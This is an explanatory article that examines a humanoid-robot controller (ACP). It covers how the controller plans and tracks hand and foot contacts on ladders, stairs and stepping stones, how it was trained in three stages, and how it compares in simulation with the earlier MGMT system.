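After the first training stage, the tracker can carry out contacts, but they still come from the reference motions. The second stage trains the planner to supply the contacts, and the third moves both networks to terrain with no reference motions.

### Labels from the tracker's own runs

The planner needs training examples that pair a situation with the contacts that should follow. The clips contain contacts, but He and colleagues take the examples from the tracker's simulated runs so that the planner learns contacts the robot can make. For example, if a hand in a clip lands at the end of a rung but the robot's hand keeps landing 4 centimetres further in, the planner learns the robot's placement. The runs also cover many more situations than the clips, because they include small stumbles and corrections.

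The labels come from hindsight. After each run, the program goes through the recording from the last step to the first, and for each body part it remembers the contact it passed most recently. Seen from any earlier step, that is the next contact. The program keeps it as a label if it meets three conditions:

- it lasts at least ten control steps, or 0.2 seconds;
- it begins within the next 75 steps, or 1.5 seconds;
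- it lies inside the planner's height scan.

Suppose that a robot's left hand is holding the third rung of a ladder. It lets go at 0.4 seconds, bumps against the fourth rung at 0.8 seconds for less than a tenth of a second, and takes hold of it at 1.0 seconds. It lets go again at 2.2 seconds and reaches the fifth rung at 2.8 seconds. The hand then gets these labels:

| Time | What the hand is doing | Next lasting contact | Label |
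|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | Holding rung 3 | Rung 4, in 0.8 s | Rung 4 |
| 0.7 s | Moving | Rung 4, in 0.3 s | Rung 4 |
| 1.1 s | Holding rung 4 | Rung 5, in 1.7 s | No contact |
| 1.3 s | Holding rung 4 | Rung 5, in 1.5 s | Rung 5 |
| 2.5 s | Moving | Rung 5, in 0.3 s | Rung 5 |

The bump does not appear in the labels. The program also converts each contact into coordinates relative to the robot at the time of the label. If the body moves 4 centimetres forward between 0.2 and 0.7 seconds, the same spot on rung 4 might be 35 centimetres ahead in the first label and 31 in the second.

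The limit on distance can matter more than the limit on time. If the robot walks towards a ladder at 0.6 metres a second and grasps a rung 30 centimetres in front of its body, the rung comes within the scan's 80-centimetre reach only 0.83 seconds before contact. The planner then gets little more than half of the nominal 1.5 seconds' notice.

A well-known precedent for learning from hindsight is *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), which trained a simulated robot arm to move objects to a goal. If the arm pushed a box to the wrong place, the program also stored the attempt as if that place had been the goal, so it could learn from failures. In a test puzzle that involved matching a pattern by flipping one bit at a time, a standard algorithm solved patterns of up to 13 bits without this relabelling and up to 50 bits with it.

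ACP's planner uses only successful runs because contacts are a means of reaching a goal, and a handhold in a run that ended in a fall may have caused the fall. Any place where a box ends up, by contrast, can serve as a goal, even if the run failed.

In the second stage, a run is successful if it starts within the first 10% of a clip and gets through at least 90% of it. Because runs now start at random points in the clips, only about one in ten can qualify. The labelled moments go into a replay buffer, which lets the planner learn from them repeatedly. PPO has to discard its experience after each round because it needs data from the current policy. The planner's labels stay valid longer because they record contacts that happened, such as a hand landing on a rung, whatever the tracker does later. In each PPO round, the planner makes ten updates, each using 4,096 stored moments, to better predict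 whether and where contacts will happen.

### Handing over from true to predicted contacts

Until now, the tracker has received only correct contacts. If the program switched to the planner's predictions all at once, the tracker would face errors it had never practised with. He and colleagues therefore make the change gradually, following this schedule:

$$\eta(u)=\begin{cases}0 & u\le u_0\\[2pt] \dfrac{u-u_0}{N} & u_0<u<u_0+N\\[2pt] 1 & u\ge u_0+N\end{cases}$$

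Here $u$ counts the rounds of PPO, and the change starts at round $u_0$ and takes $N$ rounds. One copy of the schedule, $\eta_{\text{obs}}$, controls the tracker's inputs. At each control step, each simulated robot gets the planner's whole contact plan with probability $\eta_{\text{obs}}$ and the true contacts otherwise. The program never averages the two, because an average could put a target between two rungs.

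The other copy, $\eta_{\text{rew}}$, starts later and governs the rewards. It reduces the three rewards for matching the clip's contacts and brings in a new one for reaching the planned contacts. He and colleagues don't give the round numbers. If the inputs began to change at round 1,000 and the rewards at round 2,000, and each change took 2,000 rounds, training would go as follows:

| Round | Plans from the planner | Weights of the three clip-contact rewards | Weight of the planned-contact reward |
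|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 5, 2, 1 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 50% | 5, 2, 1 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 100% | 2.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 4,000 | 100% | 0, 0, 0 | 1.5 |

The delay is probably there because an untrained planner makes bad plans. At round 2,000 in this example, half of the tracker's instructions come from the planner, but the reward still depends on the true contacts. If a plan puts the hand beside the rung, the tracker still earns the most reward by reaching for the rung. If both changes had started together, the tracker would have earned reward for going to the wrong place.

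*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) used the same kind of handover to train programs that write a sentence word by word. Such a program normally trains with the correct previous word as input, but in use it has only its own previous word, which may be wrong. Gradually replacing the correct words with the program's own during training raised a standard score for image captions from 28.8 to 30.6. Using only the program's own words from the start lowered the score to 11.2.

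Bengio and colleagues also tried choosing once per sentence, instead of once per word, whether the program would use its own words. The results were about as poor as when it always did, and they suspected that early errors built on one another. ACP makes a new random choice at every control step, so bad plans rarely last long early on. When the planner supplies a fifth of the plans, the chance that it supplies them for five given steps in a row is 1 in 3,125.

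The new reward for planned contacts is

$$1.5\exp\left(-\frac{\sum_b m_b\,\lVert\mathbf{p}_b-\hat{\mathbf{p}}_b\rVert^2}{\max\left(1,\sum_b m_b\right)}\right)$$

where $\mathbf{p}_b$ is the present position of body part $b$ in metres, $\hat{\mathbf{p}}_b$ is its planned contact, and $m_b$ is 1 if the plan includes a contact for that part and 0 otherwise. It is very lenient. With four planned contacts, a hand that is 25 centimetres from its target costs the robot only about 0.02 points.

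A stricter reward might encourage the robot to let go of a rung too early. The formula applies at every step and the plan looks up to 1.5 seconds ahead, so a hand still holding one rung may already have the next as its target. But because the reward is lenient, it can't teach the tracker to place a hand accurately. In the third stage, the tracker has to learn that mostly from the consequences of falling or getting stuck.

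### Practising without reference motions

The third stage adds 32 terrain configurations with a goal but no clip. They include stairs (some with side walls), slopes, rough ground, gaps, balance beams, narrow slats, paired stepping stones, separate platforms of different heights, boxes and irregular climbing obstacles. He and colleagues give exact ranges for ladders and vaulting walls:

| Property | Terrain with clips | Terrain without clips |
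|---|---|---|
| Slope of ladder | 50° or 60° | 50–65° |
| Distance between rungs | 25 cm | 20–30 cm |
| Length of rungs | 1 m | 1–2 m |
| Height of vaulting wall | 50 cm | 47–53 cm |
| Thickness of vaulting wall | 20 cm | 16–22 cm |
| Width of vaulting wall | 2 m | 1.2–2 m |

The program also turns the walls by up to 10 degrees and tilts them slightly. The ladder variations take the robot beyond the demonstrations, since repeating the recorded reach would make it miss rungs 20 or 30 centimetres apart. For vaulting, the height changes by only 3 centimetres either way. By contrast, *Learning Whole-Body Humanoid Locomotion via Motion Generation and Motion Tracking* reports that MGMT's tracker was fine-tuned on hurdles from 25 to 55 centimetres high.

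**Rewards for reaching the goal.** The goal is on a reachable patch of terrain, and the robot has up to 15 seconds to get there. While it is more than half a metre away horizontally, the robot earns 40 points at every step in which it moves towards the goal at more than 0.1 metres a second without exceeding a speed limit. The limit is 0.8 metres a second on certain stairs and 2 elsewhere. Any speed in between earns the same, so this term gives no direct incentive to rush.

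Only horizontal speed counts, so the rule is fairly demanding on ladders. At a slope of 60 degrees, the robot has to climb at more than 0.2 metres a second along the ladder to earn the points, and it gets none while its body pauses to let a hand move.

Within half a metre of the goal, the robot gets the 40 points without having to move, except when it is practising getting up. It can earn up to 20 more for standing properly:

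$$20\exp\left(-\frac{d_{\text{foot}}+d_{\text{tilt}}+d_q}{3}\right)$$

Here $d_{\text{foot}}$ is the share of the robot's feet that are off the ground, $d_{\text{tilt}}$ measures how far it leans, and $d_q$ is the average difference between its joint angles and the default posture. The robot also has to be within 20 centimetres of the right height and within about 29 degrees of the right heading. With one foot raised and everything else perfect, it gets 16.9 points.

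A robot can still earn the 40 points while standing on the floor beside a platform if the goal on the platform is less than half a metre from the edge. It misses the other 20, though, and the rules for difficulty levels and for the planner's buffer both require the right height.

The terrain has ten levels of difficulty, set by step height, gap width or the spacing of the stones. The rules for moving between levels follow Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), who trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their robots moved up a level after crossing the terrain and down after covering less than half the required distance. Robots that completed the top level went back to a random one, so that the policy would not lose the ability to cross easier terrain.

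In ACP, a simulated robot can move up after it gets within half a metre of the goal at the right height and finishes the episode without a failure that ends it early. One lucky run is not enough, because the program also keeps a running success score:

$$s \leftarrow 0.8\,s + 0.2\,I$$

where $I$ is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure. The score must be above 0.5. Starting from zero, it takes four successes in a row, which raise it to 0.20, 0.36, 0.49 and 0.59. The robot moves down if it never gets within a metre of the goal. Distances count only while its height is within 10 centimetres of the goal's, so a robot standing underneath a platform doesn't qualify as close.

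Training starts with demonstration clips because a robot given only goal rewards may never discover how to climb. Wang, Mungai and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simulated G1 in *Generalizing from References using a Multi-Task Reference and Goal-Driven RL Framework*. They trained a separate policy for each skill, both to imitate a reference motion and to reach freely chosen goals. Without the imitation task, the robot never managed to walk up to a box and climb or jump onto it. It rushed at the goal and failed to use the box. It did get down from a box in 98% of trials, often by jumping off, which is easy to discover.

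When Wang and colleagues mixed imitation and goal-reaching from the start instead of beginning with mostly imitation, success at climbing and jumping up was again zero. Imitation alone did well from the usual starting position, but when they varied the start widely, it succeeded at climbing only 53% of the time, compared with 76% for the full method.

Clips aren't strictly necessary, however. Wang and colleagues trained a comparison policy with carefully handcrafted rewards and no reference motion, and it climbed the box every time from the usual start and 53% of the time from varied starts. The experiments involve one obstacle and one skill per policy, but they support ACP's training order, in which goal-reaching begins only after two stages of imitation.

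Some of the simulated robots keep practising the original clips so the tracker doesn't forget them. These robots still earn reward for copying the body's movement, but the planner now supplies their contacts.

The two tasks give rewards on very different scales. A perfect copy of a clip now earns at most 8.5 points per step before penalties, while a robot standing at its goal can earn over 60. A single critic would also have to predict both from different information, since only the clips have a reference motion. He and colleagues therefore add a second critic for the goal tasks, which receives the distance and height difference to the goal, the planned contacts and the time used so far. They also rescale the advantages of the two groups separately so that the larger values from the goal tasks don't outweigh those from the clips. Wang and colleagues solved the same problem with one critic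 and an extra input that identifies the task.

A new critic's estimates are practically random and could spoil a tracker that already works, so the goal runs train only the new critic for the first 500 rounds. During those rounds, the tracker keeps learning from the clips. It starts learning from the goal runs afterwards.

### Returning successful runs to the planner

On the new terrain, the planner proposes contacts, the tracker tries to carry them out, and the successful runs become training examples for the planner. A run counts as successful if the robot at any point comes within half a metre of the goal horizontally and 10 centimetres vertically, even if it falls over afterwards.

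If the robot gets within 20 centimetres of the goal, the program cuts the recording at the first step where it does. This keeps the buffer from filling with long periods of standing at the goal, when no new contact is about to happen.

Each piece of terrain has its own section of the buffer, so a ladder climb doesn't lose its place to a walk across flat ground. To decide which runs to remove, the program scores each run by the joints' mechanical work divided by the starting horizontal distance to the goal. If two runs start 3 metres from the goal and take 600 and 900 joules, they score 200 and 300 joules per metre, and the program favours keeping the first. Distances under half a metre count as half a metre, so that very short runs don't get extremely high scores.

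To draw the planner's examples from these runs, the program picks a type of terrain, then a piece of that terrain, then a moment, choosing uniformly at random each time. This keeps stairs from dominating just because robots succeed on them more often. The runs that follow clips have a separate buffer, which contributes to each batch in proportion to its size. If it held 200,000 moments and the goal buffer held 600,000, a batch of 4,096 would contain 1,024 moments from the clip-following runs.

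The labels record the contacts the robot made, even if they differ from the plan. If the planner aims for the edge of a stepping stone, but the foot lands 6 centimetres further in and the robot reaches its goal, the planner learns the safer position. It can therefore improve on its own earlier plans, which it couldn't do by training on its predictions alone.

### Recycling contacts or whole movements

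He and colleagues describe their loop as similar to the one in *PARC* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which teaches a simulated character to do parkour. PARC starts with about 14 minutes of motion capture. A generator learns from this data and produces complete movements for new terrain, and a tracker learns to carry them out in a physics simulation. The movements the tracker completes are added to the dataset, and the generator trains again.

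Over four rounds, the tracker's success rate on generated test movements rose from 27% to 68%. Part of this gain may come from the generator, because each tracker was tested on movements from its own round's generator, and those movements also improved.

PARC needs its physics simulation because generated movements can be physically impossible. Xu and colleagues trained one generator on movements that had not gone through the simulation, and some of its characters changed direction in mid-air. Its motion was excessively jerky in 18.7% of frames, compared with 4.4% for the second-round generator, which had trained on corrected movements. ACP's new examples need no such correction because every contact in the buffer comes from a simulated run.

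PARC has the advantage of giving its tracker a full movement to copy on each new terrain, while ACP's tracker has only the goal, up to nine contact points and the skills it has already learned. But PARC's generator takes about 12 seconds to produce half a second of motion in batches of 32, which is far too slow for a robot that has to react as it moves.

MGMT's generator is fast enough to run on the robot, but its developers froze it while fine-tuning the tracker, so the generator learned nothing from the new terrain. The tracker learned to compensate for poor movements, and sometimes walked the robot around a box when the generated motion was to climb it. In ACP, both networks continue to learn.

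### What the training cost

| Stage | Duration | RTX 4090 cards | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker with true contacts | 24 hours | 3 | 72 |
| Planner and handover | 45 hours | 2 | 90 |
| Terrain without clips | 54 hours | 4 | 216 |
| Total | 123 hours | | 378 |

The three stages take about five days in sequence, or nearly 16 days' work for a single RTX 4090. This is a consumer graphics card, so a university laboratory can afford to repeat the training. The last stage takes more than half of the computing time. The total excludes the mapping network, the walking policy that supplied some of the clips, and any unsuccessful attempts. PARC took about a month on one A6000 workstation card, or roughly 720 GPU-hours, but the comparison is only rough because the hardware and task differ.

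### Where the loop can fail

The tracker learns from failures as well as successes, because PPO makes actions that turned out badly less likely, but the planner gets no examples from failed runs. If no robot ever crosses a certain obstacle by putting a knee on its edge, the planner gets no label for that contact on that obstacle, however well it might work.

Several parts of the design make this less likely. The clips give the robot a workable way of climbing before it meets new terrain, and the lower difficulty levels let it succeed on easier versions first. Contacts also differ slightly from the plan, because the tracker's actions vary randomly and its contact targets contain errors of up to 10 centimetres. The contact reward is lenient, so the tracker loses almost nothing by departing from a bad plan, and it earns a large reward for reaching the goal.

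These variations mostly stay close to what the robot already does. They may shift a hand along a rung, but are unlikely to produce an entirely new way of crossing a wall. *Self-Imitation Learning* (2018) showed that repeating past successes can help with hard exploration problems, but it also suggests that some phases of learning may need more exploration and others more repetition. The preference for low mechanical work could further reduce the variety of movements. If a quick leap onto a box takes less work than a steadier climb with the hands, the leap is more likely to stay in the buffer.

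Learning only from successes also hides how risky a contact is. Suppose 100 robots step on the edge of a stone and 90 fall, while 100 others step on the middle and 10 fall. The buffer receives 10 examples of the edge and 90 of the middle, so the planner will favour the middle. But if all 200 step on the edge, the buffer receives only the 20 successful runs, with no record of the 180 falls.

Successful runs can contain mistakes, too. If a knee catches on a rung for half a second before the robot frees it, the contact passes the 0.2-second test and becomes a label. Such a run probably uses extra energy, so it is more likely to drop out of the buffer later. He and colleagues did not test the loop without the energy rule or with examples from failed runs, so the size of these effects is unknown.

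## Tests in simulation

To find out which parts of the design matter, He and colleagues trained altered versions of ACP and compared them with the original in simulation. They changed the tracker's commands, the planner's network and the amount of training. They also compared the finished system with MGMT, an earlier controller from the same laboratory.

### The test terrain

The tests use three groups of terrain, two of which the finished system already knows from training:

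| Group | Contents | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| With reference motions | 123 configurations | The same 123 |
| Goal-reaching, without reference motions | 32 configurations | The same 32, in the third stage |
| Unseen | Goal-reaching terrain, combined or altered | Not in this form |

He and colleagues divide each of the first two groups into four categories, according to how much support the terrain offers and which parts of the body the robot needs:

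| | Feet only | Whole body |
|---|---|---|
| Dense: broad, continuous supports | Stairs, slopes, level ground | Boxes, sitting down, getting up |
| Sparse: small or narrow supports | Stepping stones, beams, slats, small pillars | Ladders, vaulting walls |

On stepping stones, the robot has to place each foot precisely, but its feet still alternate as in ordinary walking. It can put its hands almost anywhere on top of a box, but it has to coordinate its arms and legs. Ladders and walls require both precision and coordination.

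The finished system trained on the first two groups of tests, so a high score on them means that the training worked and that the robot kept its older skills while learning new ones. It is weak evidence of how ACP would cope with an unfamiliar obstacle. The 32 goal-reaching configurations are new only to versions of ACP whose training stopped after the second stage. For those versions, they test how far the skills from the demonstrations carry over to other terrain.

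The unseen group has three categories of its own. The first consists of two goal-reaching terrains, picked at random and placed one after the other. The second adds obstacles around the area the robot is meant to use, and the planner has to ignore them. The third covers the surfaces with irregular bumps whose maximum height varies from 5 to 15 centimetres.

These arrangements are new, but the robot has practised on each of the 32 terrains that make them up. If any terrain can follow any other or itself, there are 1,024 ordered pairs. The group contains no entirely new kind of obstacle, such as a rope ladder or a heap of loose bricks. He and colleagues also show the simulated robot on scanned surfaces it did not train on, but they give no success rate for those.

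### How the tests count success

Each method ran for 3,000 attempts, or episodes, in each category. In most categories, the robot succeeded if it got within half a metre of the goal horizontally. For sitting down, standing up and getting up after a fall, it instead had to be within 10 centimetres of the right height, because the robot hardly leaves the spot in these skills and might meet the horizontal criterion before it has moved.

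The rule measures only horizontal distance, so a robot could pass some tests on boxes and platforms without climbing. If the goal were on top of a box, 30 centimetres from the edge, a robot standing on the floor with its centre 15 centimetres from the box would be 45 centimetres from the goal horizontally and would pass. The paper doesn't specify where the goals were, so it's unclear how often this happened, if at all. The same rule applied to every method, so it probably affects the comparisons between them less than the success rates themselves.

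He and colleagues also measured the contact placement error, the straight-line distance between the planned contact and the place where the body part first touched. A hand that misses a rung and touches nothing adds nothing to this error, although the robot may then fall, which would lower the success rate. A small error also doesn't prove that the contact was good, because the planner and the tracker learn from each other, and the error falls as the planned contacts and the robot's movements match more closely.

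For each success rate, the paper gives a 95% confidence interval calculated with Wilson's formula:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of successful episodes, $n$ is the number of episodes and $z$ is 1.96. A success rate of 90% in 3,000 episodes gives an interval from 88.9% to 91.0%. The formula also works for success rates at or near 0% and 100%. If all 3,000 episodes succeed, the interval runs from 99.87% to 100%, while the simplest textbook formula would give an interval of zero width.

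Each episode counts as one unit in the intervals for contact error. A robot that starts up a ladder slightly crooked may misplace every hand and foot, so counting ten such contacts as ten independent measurements would make the average look more precise than it is.

### Contacts alone and contacts with movement

Adding the reference motion to the tracker's inputs did not consistently improve its results. With contacts alone, the tracker succeeded in at least 98.5% of episodes in every category that had reference motions, so the extra inputs could have raised its success rate by at most 1.5 percentage points. A harder test, such as one where the terrain didn't quite match the reference motion, might have shown a difference between the two versions.

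### Attention against an ordinary network

To test the attention planner, He and colleagues built a second planner without attention, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) like the tracker. It takes all 939 inputs as one list, passes them through two layers of 285 units and then computes the weights of all 1,683 combinations of body part and terrain point at once. The MLP chooses from the same 187 points as the attention planner, learns from the same kind of labels and sends its plans to the tracker in the same form. It has 833,322 parameters, about 6% more than the attention planner.

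After the full training, the attention planner had the higher success rate in all four goal-reaching categories. It also did clearly better on combined terrain and among distracting obstacles. Its lead was largest on sparse whole-body terrain and among the obstacles, both of which require the planner to find a few useful points among many useless ones. One would expect this if attention helps select those points. He and colleagues don't claim a clear gain on bumpy surfaces, where keeping the foot steady is probably harder than choosing where to put it.

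The two planners have similar total parameter counts, but the parameters are distributed differently. The MLP uses 481,338 parameters (58%) to produce the terrain weights and only 2,574 to determine the contact flags, which indicate whether each contact is due. The attention planner uses 608,257 for the flags. Some of its advantage may therefore come from better contact flags rather than better contact points. Testing an MLP with an equally large flag network would have helped separate the two effects.

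He and colleagues also tested whether the attention planner was already better before practicing on the goal-reaching terrain. They froze each planner at the end of the second stage and combined it with the tracker from the end of the third. The pair with the attention planner had the higher average success rate in all three terrain groups. So contact plans learned only from runs on the demonstration terrain can guide a robot over other terrain, provided that the tracker has adapted.

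Each frozen planner was tested with its own tracker, though, and that tracker had been trained in the third stage with a better version of the same planner. As He and colleagues acknowledge, the result therefore depends on how well each planner and tracker work together, as well as on the planner itself. Giving both frozen planners the same tracker would not have fully solved this, because the tracker would already have been adapted to one of them.

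### What fine-tuning added

The third stage of training, fine-tuning, had the largest effect in these tests. It raised the success rate on sparse whole-body terrain without reference motions by 54.8 percentage points.

After two stages of training, ACP could reproduce the demonstrated skills almost perfectly but was still unreliable on ladders and vaulting walls that differed only slightly from the demonstrated ones. Predicting contacts instead of movements was not enough on its own to make it generalise broadly.

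Fine-tuning also raised the success rate and reduced the contact error in every other goal-reaching category and in all three unseen categories, while success on the terrain with reference motions stayed high. The gains on unseen terrain matter more, because the fine-tuned system had not trained on the exact terrain used in those tests. It had trained for 216 GPU-hours on the 32 goal-reaching configurations, which the version without fine-tuning had never encountered.

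He and colleagues conclude that contact guidance lets the robot adapt its demonstrated skills to new terrain without a matching movement for each one. The comparison supports this, since the robot adapted without such movements, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of the contacts. That would require fine-tuning a tracker on the same terrain with the same goals but without a contact plan, and the paper reports no such experiment.

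The biggest improvement on unseen terrain came where two obstacles followed each other. The paper interprets this as a sign of better transitions between familiar skills, but better performance on single obstacles would sharply raise success on pairs even if the transitions stayed the same. For example, if fine-tuning raised the success rate on each single obstacle from 60% to 90%, and the outcomes on the two obstacles were independent, success on a pair would rise from 36% to 81%. That is a gain of 45 points, compared with 30 for a single obstacle. A fairer measure of transitions would compare the success rate on each pair with the product of the rates on its two obstacles.

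### How MGMT works

MGMT is named for its two steps, motion generation and motion tracking. Like ACP, it uses one network to plan and another to move the joints, but it plans complete movements instead of contacts. Comparing the two systems is therefore a natural way to test whether planning contacts works better.

The generator is a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible movement remains. According to *Learning Whole-Body Humanoid Locomotion via Motion Generation and Motion Tracking*, it takes in the direction of the target, a height scan and the robot's last two postures, then produces the next half second of movement in 25 frames. Each frame has three numbers for the body's position, four for its orientation, 23 for the joint angles and 69 for the positions of 23 body parts. That makes 99 numbers per frame and 2,475 per prediction,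 although many are redundant. By comparison, ACP's planner outputs nine points and nine yes-or-no flags.

Each noise-removal step takes time, so the developers limited the generator to two. On the real robot, it produced a movement in about 0.02 seconds, and the robot received a new one every quarter of a second. Using fewer steps can make the movement rougher, which the tracker has to correct. The tracker first learns by RL to copy the movements in the training data. It then trains on the generator's output over more varied terrain, with an added reward for heading in the right direction. By the end, it follows the generated movement loosely, using its own height scan to avoid the unsafe parts.

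The original data contained one type of movement for each skill: climbing onto a 50-centimetre box, jumping down from it, vaulting over a 35-centimetre hurdle, and going up and down stairs. It also included walking in various directions. Altered copies extended the range to boxes of 35 to 75 centimetres, hurdles of 25 to 45 and steps of 15 to 20. In the final training, the robot also practised on boxes and pyramid-shaped steps of up to 85 centimetres. The lists of data and training terrain don't include ladders, stepping stones, beams, sitting down or getting up.

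On its own kind of terrain, MGMT is a strong controller. Its developers compared it with the same tracker following one fixed movement, which suited a 50-centimetre box, a 35-centimetre hurdle or 20-centimetre steps. These were the results for the highest obstacle of each kind, with 500 simulated robots per test:

| Obstacle | Fixed movement | MGMT |
|---|---|---|
| Box, 80 cm | 23.0% | 96.2% |
| Hurdle, 55 cm | 34.8% | 92.0% |
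| Stairs with 25 cm steps | 11.4% | 98.6% |

Averaged over all tested heights and angles, MGMT succeeded in 98.7% of attempts at climbing boxes, 99.0% at vaulting and 99.7% at climbing stairs. Generating a new movement for the terrain worked much better than replaying an old one, and ACP was compared with a system that could already generate such movements.

Six people worked on both systems: Junzhe He, Kehan Wen and Chong Zhang, who led the work on ACP; Zewei Zhang, the first author of the MGMT paper; and Clemens Schwarke and Marco Hutter. They knew the older system well enough to run it properly, which researchers often don't when they test somebody else's controller. They also had an interest in the newer system doing better, so the exact conditions of the comparison matter.

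### ACP against MGMT

ACP had the higher success rate in all eleven terrain categories. The gap was particularly large on sparse terrain, where He and colleagues also tested individual obstacles with 1,000 episodes each. They then designed eight obstacle courses that combine small footholds with obstacles for the whole body. On one course, the robot has to climb a box from separate slats. On others, it climbs a box across a gap or steps from slats directly onto a ladder.

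These courses had stricter rules than the other terrain. The robot had to reach the goal at the right height, follow the prescribed course, stay in its lane and keep out of the pit. Each method had 1,000 attempts at each course. ACP did better on all eight courses, with an average success rate of 92.5%, compared with 58.8% for MGMT.

On the eight obstacle courses, the robot reached the finish in an average of 92.5% of attempts. WATTBA's article describes this figure correctly, but its summary says that the robot managed 92.5% of the courses, which is impossible because seven courses would be 87.5% and all eight would be 100%.

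The gap of 33.7 percentage points is far too large to come from random variation in the test conditions. With 8,000 attempts, the uncertainty is about ±0.6 points for ACP and ±1.1 for MGMT. It is much less certain that the gap comes from planning contacts, because the paper doesn't state whether MGMT was trained with the same data or on the same terrain.

He and colleagues call MGMT the closest earlier work and cite its paper, but they don't mention retraining it. If they used the published version, MGMT was tested on ladders, slats and stepping stones without having trained on any of them, while ACP had trained on all three. A large part of the gap would then come from the training data. If they retrained MGMT on ACP's 13.2 minutes of motion and 32 goal-reaching terrains, the result would be strong evidence for contact planning. They say that retraining PHP and LLP, two controllers from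 other groups, on the same data would have been impractical, but they don't say this about MGMT, so they may or may not have retrained it.

ACP and MGMT would still differ even with the same data. ACP looks ahead up to 1.5 seconds, while MGMT looks ahead half a second. ACP's planner also learned from successful runs on new terrain, which MGMT's frozen generator couldn't do. A version of MGMT that could might have performed somewhat closer to ACP.

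The rule about staying in the lane could also have affected the result. If MGMT walked the robot around a box, as it sometimes did in its developers' tests, the detour would count as a failure on the eight courses. The same detour might have counted as a success in the ordinary terrain categories, where the robot only had to get near the goal. The paper doesn't break down MGMT's failures, so it is unclear how many were detours and how many were falls.

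Images in which both systems plan from the same robot posture give more direct evidence about contacts. In three situations, ACP's targets lie on stepping stones or ladder rungs, while some of the hand and foot positions that MGMT predicts lie where there is nothing to stand on or hold. These positions aren't always mistakes, because a full movement includes the foot's path over the gap between stones. But MGMT's plan doesn't mark which positions should carry weight, so the tracker has to infer this, and nothing forces those positions onto a solid surface. ACP's plan contains only supports, all at measured terrain points.

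Three images can illustrate this difference but can't measure how often it causes a fall. He and colleagues report results on the eight courses only for the full ACP system and MGMT. It would have been useful to also test the version of ACP with the ordinary network, which had the same supervision and contact interface as the full system. If that version had also done much better than MGMT, the contact plan itself would have looked like the main cause of ACP's advantage.

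### From one course to ten

A success rate of 92.5% means about one failure in every 13 attempts. That is impressive for courses with ladders, gaps and small footholds, but a robot at work would have to cross many obstacles. If it had the same chance on every course and the attempts were independent, the probability of completing ten in a row would be

$$0.925^{10}\approx 0.46$$

or slightly less than one half. For MGMT, the same calculation gives about 0.5%. To complete ten courses in a row nine times out of ten, a robot would need a success rate of about 99% on each.

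The calculation assumes for simplicity that failures are independent, but they may cluster on one difficult course, which the average would hide. Seven courses at 98% and one at 54% would also average 92.5%, and a robot that never had to cross the eighth course would do much better than the calculation suggests. He and colleagues chart the results for each course separately. A robot that can get up and try again may also complete its journey after a failure, if the fall didn't damage it. On the test courses, a fall into the pit counted as a failure even if the robot could have climbed out.

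### Ideal conditions

For the tests, He and colleagues switched off the sensor noise, physics variation and command delay used in training. They said they did this to isolate the performance that depends on the terrain. If a robot slips because the simulation gave it unusually smooth feet, its fall is little evidence of whether the planner chose a good foothold.

This is a sensible way to compare an attention planner with an ordinary network, but it makes the success rates a poor predictor of a real robot's performance. Map errors matter most on small supports, which the eight courses emphasise.

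ACP may lose only a few percentage points under these disturbances, because it trained with them in all three stages. MGMT also trained with noise in its inputs, and it is unclear which system would lose more. The paper does not test this, though He and colleagues could do so fairly easily, since Isaac Lab already contains all of these disturbances and the networks would need no further training.

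He and colleagues state that the confidence intervals cover the uncertainty of the evaluation but not the variation between training runs. The tests used three evaluation seeds, which are starting numbers for the random choices made during testing. A network starts training with random parameters and learns from random attempts, so two training runs with identical settings produce different controllers, and one may be noticeably better.

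If an attention planner succeeded in 93% of 3,000 episodes and an ordinary network in 90%, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance in the test episodes, but it could still disappear if the researchers trained both networks again. Better results in many categories don't rule this out, because they all come from the same trained controller, and a lucky training run could raise them together. A gain of 54.8 points is much less likely to disappear with retraining. Repeating the training would settle the smaller differences, but all three stages take 123 hours, so five complete runs of ACP would take nearly 26 days if run one after another on the same machines, not counting reruns of the ordinary network or MGMT.

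## What the real robot did and what was not measured

He and colleagues demonstrated the controller on a real G1 with ladders, stairs, boxes, thin walls, stepping stones and a balance beam, and also had the robot sit down and get up. The paper gives no success rate, number of trials or fall count for these demonstrations, and all its percentages come from simulation.

### The demonstrations

Six of the demonstrations link several skills in one run:

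- walking, climbing a ladder, jumping down;
- walking, climbing stairs, jumping down;
- climbing stairs, crossing stepping stones, going down stairs;
- going up and down stairs, climbing a box, jumping down;
- walking, vaulting over a wall, climbing a box;
- climbing stairs, crossing a beam, jumping down.

In the first run, the robot walks up to the ladder on two legs, climbs it with its hands and feet, gets onto the platform and jumps off. No one tells the controller when to switch skills. The top of the ladder is probably the hardest part, because the hands have to stop holding rungs and start pushing on a flat surface while the feet are still on the ladder.

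Four of the six runs end with a jump. A half-metre drop takes about a third of a second, and the feet reach the ground at about 3 metres a second. The controller runs 16 control steps in that time. It can move the legs into a better position for landing, but it can no longer change where the body is going.

The 92.5% figure comes from eight obstacle courses that exist only in simulation and have tighter connections between obstacles than the real runs. The scanned surfaces and the scenes in which the robot's use of a box depends on the goal also exist only in simulation.

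A person supplies the goals. In the less structured simulated scenes, these included intermediate waypoints, so a person did part of the route-finding. Someone who knows what the robot can do will tend to choose a route that suits it.

### Preparing a simulated policy for a real body

The random variation of physics and sensors, known as domain randomisation, continued through all three training stages. He and colleagues list the ranges mostly without reasons, but nearly every setting has an obvious counterpart on a real robot:

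| Setting | Range | Real-world counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Friction coefficient | 0.3 to 1.2 | Slippery and grippy surfaces |
| Restitution (bounce) | 0 to 0.5 | Harder and softer impacts |
| Torso mass | 2 kg lighter to 4 kg heavier | Added equipment, errors in the robot model |
| Mass of leg parts | ±15% | Errors in the robot model |
| Torso's centre of mass | ±2.5 cm lengthwise, ±5 cm sideways and vertically | Unevenly placed batteries, cables or equipment |
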